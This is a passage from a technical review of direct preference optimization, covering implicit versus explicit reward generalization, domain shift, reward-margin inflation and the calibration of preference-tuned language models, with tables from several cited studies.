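$$r(x,y) = \langle u,\, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Implicit and explicit rewards can share the same starting model, data and loss, but they are computed differently. The implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference makes implicit rewards depend more on the exact words of an answer.

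Their analysis freezes the network's hidden vectors and trains only the last layer. For the explicit reward, that layer is $u$. A training step on one pair then changes the reward of any other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

Suppose the training pair prefers "yes" to "no", and the hidden vectors are (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.9, 0.3) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.2) for "nope". A step of size 1 raises the explicit reward of "certainly" by 1.8 and lowers that of "nope" by 1.6. The explicit reward now ranks "certainly" above "nope", though neither word appeared in the training pair, because the network already represents them much like "yes" and "no".

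For the implicit reward, the last layer consists of the tokens' unembedding vectors, and training on the same pair changes only the vectors for "yes" and "no". The logits of "certainly" and "nope" don't change, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same and their implicit rewards remain equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token answers and frozen hidden vectors, an implicit reward ranks tokens absent from the training data with an accuracy of exactly 50%, counting each tie as half correct.

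Freezing the hidden vectors makes the implicit reward look worse than it has to be. In ordinary training, the hidden vectors also change, which can raise the logits of tokens outside the training pair, such as "certainly".

With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. A training step then changes the reward of another answer through every combination of a token in that answer and a token in the training pair. Each combination contributes the inner product of the two hidden vectors, multiplied by a coefficient $\rho$. If $a$ is the token in the other answer, $b$ the token in the training answer, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ the model's next-token distributions at those two positions, then

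$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] \;-\; p_b(a) \;-\; p_a(b) \;+\; \sum_z p_a(z)\,p_b(z)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model assigns 50% probability to "yes", 30% to "certainly" and 20% to "no" at both positions. An upward push on "yes" then has a coefficient of 0.38 for "yes" but −0.42 for "certainly". The two words are alternatives for the same position, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. Likewise, a downward push on "no" can raise the probability of "nope".

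To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed, in wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, in wordings such as "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%.

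An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward was almost always higher for the wrong answer. The first word may explain much of this. Both paraphrases of agreement began "My response would be", and two of the four rejected wordings in training also began with "My", so DPO had lowered the probability of the word that opened every correct paraphrase. This fits the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but also means that other paraphrases might have scored much higher.

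### Paraphrases, translations, math and code

Razin and colleagues also compared the rewards on ordinary preference data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, mostly general chat, or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which has correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The other test pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

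| Test pairs | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on math: explicit | Trained on math: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
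| RewardBench, math | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on all four versions of the UltraFeedback test. The implicit reward was already about 10 points behind on the original test answers. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, while translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more. Razin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that even the original test answers are a change of wording, because they express similar content to the training answers in different words. But these results show only that the implicit reward is less accurate throughout, and don't show that paraphrasing harms it more.

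The results from training on math are stronger evidence. The explicit and implicit rewards were equally accurate on new RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's math pairs the explicit reward was 98.8% accurate and the implicit reward was close to chance. This test is less controlled than paraphrasing because the problems and solutions come from a different dataset.

On code, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward, whichever data it had trained on. After training on chat, it was also 22 points more accurate on RewardBench's math pairs. Reliance on specific tokens can explain why an explicit reward loses its advantage in a new domain, but not why the implicit reward becomes more accurate, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. The implicit reward ranked RewardBench's math pairs far better after training on chat than after training on math. Its accuracy on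 those pairs may therefore come from a surface feature that happens to distinguish the correct solutions.

These results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit rewards nearly always do better on new datasets, because their study did not cover code or reasoning tasks.

Inflated training margins are unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of reward. Razin and colleagues checked that both had roughly the same training loss, below 0.04 for chat and 0.005 for math. Losses that low require average training margins of at least 3.2 and 5.3, or implied preferences of 96% and 99.5%. Both kinds of reward had thus become very confident about the training pairs, yet they differed greatly on new ones. (The researchers also report margins on the test pairs, which were mostly larger for explicit rewards. But they divided each margin by the standard deviation of the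 rewards, which removes the overall scale that inflation would change.)

The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across several learning rates and values of $\beta$. The gap remained when the implicit reward omitted the reference model, and when the explicit reward used the average of all tokens' hidden vectors instead of only the last token's.

### Whether generating gets in the way of judging

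*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* offers a rival explanation, which is that DPO is harder than training an explicit reward model because the model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. The paper also argues that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient.

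Razin and colleagues show that a model's implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even if the model can't generate correct ones, because a correct answer can have a high implicit reward and still be very unlikely. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the trained model's total probability of correct answers is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\delta$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still give one only once in 45 million.

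They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method efficiently finds a valid one in every large graph. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices each. Each preferred answer was a valid cycle, and each rejected answer was an ordering of the vertices that did not form one.

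| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 new graphs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although its model wrote no correct cycles when the researchers sampled one answer for each training and test graph. The Manacá model was similarly better at ranking refusals than at writing them.

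This result refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can judge. The difficulty of generating may still matter for DPO, because users receive the answers that the model writes. Razin and colleagues accept that it may help explain why models trained with DPO sometimes do worse than models trained with reinforcement learning. Limited capacity is also a poor explanation for the results above, since both kinds of reward fitted their training data almost perfectly. The argument about large vocabularies is closer to Razin and colleagues' own account, because in both the problem comes from the way DPO learns through individual tokens.

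### When correct ranking is guaranteed

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which an implicit reward can be expected to rank new pairs correctly, which neither set of experiments establishes. They study contextual preference accuracy, which is implicit-reward accuracy over the whole population of judgments. Its maximum is below 100% when judges disagree. For example, if 80% of judges agree on each pair, no model can exceed 80%.

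Write $P$ for a model's accuracy, $L$ for its average loss on the same population, and $P^*$ and $L^*$ for the best possible values. Then

$$P^* - P \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}$$

A loss within 0.005 of its minimum guarantees an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Wills and colleagues distinguish three causes that keep the loss above its minimum.

First, the network may be too small to represent the best scores. Second, the preferences may not fit any set of scores, however large the network. Suppose 75% of judges prefer answer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, so A must score 2.2 above C, and 90% of judges should prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no scores can match all three figures. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A.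 The sum here is 1.1 + 1.1 − 1.1 = 1.1, and it would be zero if the preferences fit the model. The mismatch raises the lowest loss DPO can reach, although in this example the scores can still rank all three answers correctly.

The third cause is limited data. For this part, Wills and colleagues assume that the model clips every reward to lie between $-B$ and $B$. One term in their bound on the excess loss, which holds with probability $1-\alpha$ for $n$ training pairs, is

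$$2\log\!\left(1+e^{2B}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 100,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this term is 0.018 when $B$ is 1 and 0.17 when $B$ is 10. Even if every other source of error were zero, the guarantee would allow accuracy to fall 19 points short of the best possible in the first case and 59 points short in the second, which is too far for the guarantee to be useful. The bound therefore gets weaker as larger rewards are allowed. But it only limits the error and doesn't predict it, so it doesn't show that inflated rewards rank new pairs less accurately. Standard DPO also doesn't clip its rewards.

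The theory also assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs, which excludes translations and new subjects. As Wills and colleagues point out, the theory does not determine the absolute probabilities, so both answers may still become less likely.

### How trained models handle unfamiliar prompts

DPO can move probability to text outside the training pairs, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also observed, so ranking accuracy alone cannot determine how the model itself behaves. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the model's behavior directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models to summarize informal Reddit posts, then had them summarize news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning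 methods.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO and similar methods specialize too much in the training domain, but the win rates on news articles support a weaker conclusion. DPO raised the win rate on news articles by 22 points over fine-tuning alone, to about the same level as PPO and GRPO. Its gap is large because its win rate on Reddit posts was so high, and the gap was already 29 points before any training.

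Whether the model was fine-tuned before DPO mattered more. Without prior fine-tuning, the DPO model still won 85% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 38% on news. This pattern also depends on the model. For OLMo-3-7B, the other model in the study, the gap after DPO on Reddit data was no more than one point, with or without prior fine-tuning.

A general-purpose judge can miss failures on unfamiliar prompts. After training on answers from an engineering forum, the Llama model explained a roasting technique mainly in terms of heat, fat and fire risk. A standard judge gave the model's answers to cooking questions a win rate of 61.5%. The win rate fell to 57.6% when Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers whose style didn't suit the subject.

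Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* that safety training with DPO carries over well to new prompts. They trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then counted how often each model gave a harmful answer to an unsafe request, both on held-out prompts from that dataset and on two unfamiliar collections. KTO learns from labels on single answers, and ORPO combines fine-tuning with a preference term in one loss.

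| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

DPO and PPO were clearly the safest on unfamiliar prompts, and DPO's rate of needless refusals stayed near 2% or below. The model trained with fine-tuning alone had seen no safety data, so comparing it with them is uneven. Janiak and colleagues also kept only training pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and this kind of contrast seems to protect refusals.

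DPO can also make a model less safe on familiar prompts. Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on a larger model's safe answers to requests about violence. A moderation tool then flagged about 4% of the fine-tuned model's answers to such requests. After they ran DPO with the same safe answers as preferred and the dataset's original answers as rejected, the tool flagged 37%. KTO and ORPO caused no such increase with the same data, and neither did DPO in Llama-3.1-8B. Likelihood displacement could explain the result, but the researchers did not track the probabilities of the safe answers.

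Results from two studies of other tasks support combining DPO with supervised fine-tuning. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared the two methods on reasoning problems that required either the answer format used in training or a different one. Models learned the familiar format fastest with fine-tuning, did better on the unfamiliar one with DPO, and generalized best overall with DPO plus a fine-tuning loss. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) used a similar combination to train models to call software tools. The combination scored 57.2% on a test set of live tasks, compared with 51.5% for fine-tuning alone. A version without initial fine-tuning scored zero on the paper's robustness tests.

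### Whether larger margins go with worse generalization

A study would have to measure margins as well as behavior to connect poor generalization with reward inflation. Karouzos et al. and Janiak et al. compared only the models' outputs. Janiak et al. ran DPO for five epochs with $\beta$ at 0.1, which may well have produced large margins, but they did not measure them, so their safety results cannot count as evidence against a connection.

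*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tracks a model's abilities as its margin grows. The researchers trained the model using DPO with rewards averaged over tokens and an extra term that rewards imitating the preferred answers. The margin reached about 7, and at least 96% of its growth came from falling rewards for rejected answers, while the preferred answers' rewards barely changed. Some abilities declined much more than others. Formatting problems were not consistently worse at larger margins, and the researchers' preregistered prediction about margins on held-out pairs was wrong. Because the margin grows as training continues, the additional training may have caused the declines in ability, rather than the margin itself.

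*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) measured much larger margins after training on math and code, with final values of 465, 257 and 160 on three benchmarks. Adding noise to the preference labels at a rate of 0.1 reduced these to between 41 and 46, as expected if conflicting labels give the loss a finite optimum. These margins were measured on the tasks used for training, so they don't show how the models would behave on unfamiliar tasks.

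*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares two variants of DPO that set a separate target margin for each preference pair. The variant that ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs more accurately did worse on RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2, which are less like the training data. The paper explains this with a theoretical bound on errors for simple linear rewards, which is tighter for the other variant because its margin term is smaller. This fits the idea that large margins harm generalization, but the two variants also use preference labels collected in different ways, so the margins may not be the cause.

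## What inflation does to calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For a model trained with DPO, confidence can mean three things. The implied preference is the probability, calculated from the margin, that a judge would pick one answer over another. The answer probability is the probability the model assigns to its answer to a factual question. The stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "9 out of 10".

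Inflation makes implied preferences too extreme almost by definition. It is much harder to show that inflation also distorts answer probabilities or stated confidence, which matter more to people who rely on the model's answers.

### Expected calibration error

Most studies measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). In the version that Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, use, researchers sort a model's $N$ answers by confidence into ten bins of equal width. They then compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

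$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty of its answers have an average confidence of 95%, but only 45 of them (75%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%.

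A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers to check. This model gets 71 answers right, so it would have an ECE of zero if its confidence were 71% on every question. Some studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with the same confidence in every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

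### Implied preferences compared with real judges

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses, a margin of 4 implies a 98.2% probability that the response with the higher reward is preferred, so about one judgment in 56 should go the other way.

Margins of 4 on every pair would imply that two judges agree 96% of the time, but real judges disagree much more often. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the same share of judges favored the better answer in every pair, that share would be about 84%, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. The right margin would then be about 1.65.

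However, agreement can vary between pairs. Judges would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A margin of 4 would then be too small for the clear pairs and much too large for the others. An average agreement rate can therefore show that margins are too large across a dataset, but not that a particular pair's margin is too large. A better check is whether the favored answer wins about 98% of the time among held-out pairs where the implied preference is about 98%.

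A model can be overconfident in this way and still rank every pair correctly. If 84% of judges favor the better answer in every pair, a model with a margin of 4 on each has an average loss of 0.66. The best possible loss is 0.44, and a model that has learned nothing, with margins of zero, has a loss of 0.69. Once the margins pass about 4.2, the loss is worse than it would be with margins of zero.

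The error is also easy to correct by dividing every margin by the same number, fitted on held-out pairs. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any ranking. The error matters mainly to developers who use the implied preference as a probability, such as to decide which automatically labeled pairs are certain enough to train on.

### How the problem could reach factual answers

An explicit reward model can have inflated margins without affecting what the language model writes, until someone trains it on those scores. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) points out that DPO has to change the log-probabilities of many tokens to make a large change in reward.

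How much this affects each token depends on the length of the answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 4 requires the log-probability gap between two answers to widen by 40. If the answers are 200 tokens each, the change averages 0.1 per token. If they are single letters, the whole change falls on one token, and the odds of one letter over the other grow by a factor of more than $10^{17}$.

Even a correct margin can produce near certainty. If 80% of judges favor one letter, the correct margin is 1.39, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that margin multiplies the odds of that letter by about a million. As with answer length, a low $\beta$ can produce this effect without any inflation.

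Most preference data consist of long answers, so overconfidence would have to spread from long answers to exam questions. The squeezing effect could explain this spread, because it raises the probability of whichever token is already most likely, correct or not. But squeezing can begin well before margins are inflated.

### Calibration error after DPO

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions by taking each model's next-token probabilities for the letters A to D and rescaling them to add up to one. Three of their four models were trained with DPO: a Llama 3.1 model from the Tulu project, OLMo 2 7B and a version of Mistral 7B. They describe the fourth, Vicuna 7B, as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

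All four were overconfident, with ECE between 14% and 20% on 2,000 questions from three exam-style datasets. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to preference collapse, which occurs when

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The model favors the preferred answer more strongly than judges do. Researchers have argued that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

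Preference collapse differs from inflation because the ratio leaves out both $\beta$ and the reference model. In the example of two letters with 80% agreement, a model with the correct margin of 1.39 has collapsed completely by this definition if the reference model gave the letters equal probability. The study also neither varied nor measured the margin.

Vicuna's ECE of 14.2% may have arisen without any preference training. The appendix describes it only as a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. Xiao and colleagues show calibration at earlier training stages only for Tulu, so their results for the other two DPO models cannot show how much of the error DPO added.

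### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

To work out when a repair lowers accuracy, Xiao and colleagues imagine the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. They call less accurate models calibratable, because these could in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A more accurate model is non-calibratable. It must have some calibration error, or it would itself be the most accurate model with an ECE of zero.

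Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any accuracy there is a model whose distance from the ideal model's probabilities is at most twice the gap in accuracy, and that its ECE is no larger than this distance. For example, if the ideal model is 60% accurate, some model with 50% accuracy has an ECE of at most 20%. The theorem does not limit the error of every model with that accuracy, and nobody knows the threshold for a real network. Xiao and colleagues judge which regime a model is in by whether a repair works, so their theory is more useful for describing their results than for predicting them.

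Their fix for calibratable models, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 exam questions. An extra term that penalized calibration error made little difference, so they report results without it, and CFT is in effect ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

A second version, regularized CFT, also trains on the text of the questions and does include a calibration term. It sorts the questions into bins by confidence, measures each bin's accuracy, and pulls the model's confidence toward that accuracy. The table also includes temperature scaling, an older method that divides all logits by one number fitted on a validation set. This makes predictions less extreme without changing which answer is most likely.

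| Model | ECE: original | ECE: temperature scaling | ECE: CFT | ECE: regularized CFT | Accuracy: original, CFT, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 62%, 64%, 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 43%, 45%, 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 62%, 66%, 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 63%, 65%, 83% |

CFT removed most of the error without reducing accuracy. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred the repaired models' answers to the originals' 46% to 62% of the time, so the repair did not undo the benefits of preference training. Regularized CFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on these datasets, but on science questions from another dataset it was about as accurate as CFT. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the calibration term alone, ECE fell to about 1% or less, but accuracy fell to around 25%, the level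 of random guessing.

CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less secure. On the science questions, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CFT for Vicuna and nearly the same ECE for Tulu. With 14 bins instead of 10, it also had a lower ECE than CFT for OLMo 2 on the original datasets.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, focuses on this problem of transfer, where a temperature that suits one set of questions often does not suit another. Their method fine-tunes the model on correct answers while adjusting a separate temperature and offset for each token to make predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible. This needs no correct answers for the held-out inputs, but it relies on the model already being overconfident. The researchers report particular gains on unfamiliar subjects.

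CFT's success does not show what caused the miscalibration. Training on correct answers penalizes confident mistakes directly, so it should help whether the overconfidence came from DPO, earlier fine-tuning or the format of the questions.

### Comparing training methods on Qwen3-4B

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the allowed labels. For math and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" compared with "No". The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

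| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes models overconfident, even though it lowered ECE, a drop they attribute to higher accuracy. That explanation fits the classification tasks, where the model was almost always nearly certain, so ECE roughly equaled the error rate. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, accuracy rose by 9.7 points and ECE fell by 8.2. But on trivia questions without supporting documents, accuracy fell by about one point while ECE fell from 25.5% to 17.2%, so the model's confidence must have become more realistic. The lower AUROC is better evidence of harm, because it means confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

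The test is a poor guide to ordinary DPO. For classification and self-assessment, each rejected answer was a wrong label chosen at random, and for math and trivia it was an empty string. A model can learn to prefer any answer over an empty one without learning which answers are correct. Training on single-label pairs also leaves the model little room for uncertainty. With $\beta$ at 0.05, even a modest margin of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about 22,000.

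The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its average confidence rounded to 100.0% in nine of ten bins, so DPO could hardly make it more confident there. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration at the end of training, but it doesn't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

Xie and colleagues tested the repair on a retrieval task in which the model looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. For the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to zero or one. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so developers could control the cost of retrieval by adjusting the threshold.

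### Studies of the whole training sequence

Comparisons between base models and their finished chat versions show much larger changes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five such pairs, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 22,000 trivia questions. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. ECE ranged from 1.7% to 9.7% for the base models and from 26% to 40% for the chat models. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat models.

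The chat models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate, and the two versions saw different prompts. Huang and colleagues therefore gave some chat models the base models' plain format. Wrong answers at high confidence were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, from which they conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase. Their counts suggest otherwise. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the extra errors in Mistral 7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. (The counts for Qwen3-8B's chat version also differ between the two experiments, 1,768 in one and 924 in the other, so the exact ratios are unreliable.)

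Even the part of the miscalibration that comes from the weights cannot be attributed to preference training, because finished chat models have also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues studied the stages separately in LLaMA-7B and found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions worsened calibration, increasingly so with more epochs. Three epochs of reinforcement learning afterwards caused no significant further harm. Synthetic instructions worsened calibration more than human-written ones, which suggests that narrow, repetitive data may contribute to overconfidence.

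The study's reinforcement learning used PPO, not DPO, and trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The study also found that LoRA limits the damage during instruction tuning, so LoRA may have hidden some effect of reinforcement learning as well. Even so, the result is a good reason not to blame the last stage of training for all the miscalibration in a finished model.

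The measured effect of tuning on calibration also depends on the metric. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families on five benchmarks. ECE improved after tuning in some cases, including OLMo-7B on HellaSwag and Llama 3 8B on humanities questions. With static calibration error, which covers the probabilities of all the options instead of only the top one, those improvements disappeared or reversed.

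The result also depended on how confidence was measured. When Oh and Hwang scored each option by its least likely token, some models improved even on static calibration error. When they used the probability of the option's letter instead, static calibration error rose for every model and task. They regard this combination of metric and scoring method as the strictest test, because the letters avoid overlap in the options' wording. The test still compares finished models, so it shows that calibration worsened at some point after pre-training but doesn't show that DPO was the cause.

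### Confidence in words

Stated confidence is text, so preference training can change it as it changes length or tone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering commonsense questions. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave high ratings more consistently than they had before preference training.

Leng and colleagues traced this to the reward. They took answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models tended to score the same answer higher when it had a high rating, even when the answer was bad. The implicit reward of Tulu 2 7B, a DPO-trained model, had the same bias. Training on a reward with this bias will make a model's wording more confident, whether or not the reward's margins are inflated.

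Their remedy for DPO, calibrated DPO, adds two comparisons to the loss. Write $y^{+}$ for an answer with a high rating attached and $y^{-}$ for the same answer with a low one. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big) - w\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w^{+})-\hat r(y_w^{-})\big) + \log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l^{-})-\hat r(y_l^{+})\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the new terms. The model learns to attach high confidence to preferred answers and low confidence to rejected ones. The table gives the average ECE of stated confidence over the six benchmarks, calculated from their results for Mistral 7B.

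| Training | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.6% | 34.2% |
| DPO | 39.5% | 32.9% |
| DPO, then more DPO on the new pairs | 32.5% | 24.1% |
| DPO, then calibrated DPO | 26.4% | 18.4% |

Calibrated DPO had the lowest average error, although it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO when answering directly on SciQ, a set of science questions. It reduced accuracy only slightly. But the first two rows show that ordinary DPO had hardly changed the error, and further DPO without the confidence terms reduced it. If growing margins by themselves made stated confidence less accurate, more DPO should usually have increased the error. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

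### Whether margin growth is the cause

Most of these studies show that calibration is poor after a series of training stages that included preference optimization, but none shows that growing margins make factual answers miscalibrated.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a causal test. They changed the DPO loss to cap the margin at a level that depended on the model's uncertainty, then trained Mistral 7B for several epochs. The best result had 850 fewer high-confidence errors than standard DPO, a 35% reduction, which implies about 1,560 errors instead of about 2,400. Performance on general reasoning tests held up.

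This is direct evidence that changing the loss can reduce overconfidence. It is weaker evidence about the margin, because a ceiling also limits how far the whole model moves from the reference, and less movement alone could reduce overconfidence. The ceiling also depends on entropy, so the method responds to uncertainty as well as to the size of the margin. Huang and colleagues support their account with measurements from the network's last layers, where the logit gap between competing tokens grows past 4 for wrong answers. This gap is different from the DPO margin.

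*TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs and reports lower expected calibration error (ECE) than standard DPO. But it calculates ECE partly from the confidence of a verifier and a judge, so the result does not measure the calibration of the trained model's answer probabilities alone.

Any effect on the model's factual answers has to come from changes in log-probability, not from the size of the margin itself. A margin of 4 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 16 at $\beta = 0.4$ both require the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers to widen by 40. The two margins imply different preferences, but the same model could produce both, with the same answers to every factual question.

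### An experiment to separate the causes

A clean test of how inflation affects calibration would start two training runs from the same supervised model, whose calibration is known, and use the same preference pairs, each judged by many people. The first run would use each answer's share of the votes in the loss, which keeps the best margin finite wherever judges disagree. The second would treat every majority as unanimous, which removes the upper limit on the margin. Both runs would use the same $\beta$, data order and number of updates. The pairs should contain no exam questions, and the two answers in each pair should be similar in length and tone so that the model cannot learn confident wording directly.

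A third run would continue supervised fine-tuning until the model's KL divergence from the reference matched that of the DPO models. This would show how much calibration changes when a model moves away from the reference without preference training. At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure held-out margins, ECE and AUROC on factual questions, and stated confidence. They would repeat the experiment with several random seeds and values of $\beta$.

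If inflation causes overconfident answers, ECE should rise more in the run without an upper limit, and the difference should remain between checkpoints with the same KL divergence and accuracy. If moving away from the reference model is the cause, the three runs should have similar ECE at the same KL divergence. If earlier fine-tuning caused most of the overconfidence, ECE should already be high at the start and change little in either DPO run.

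## What happens when training limits inflation

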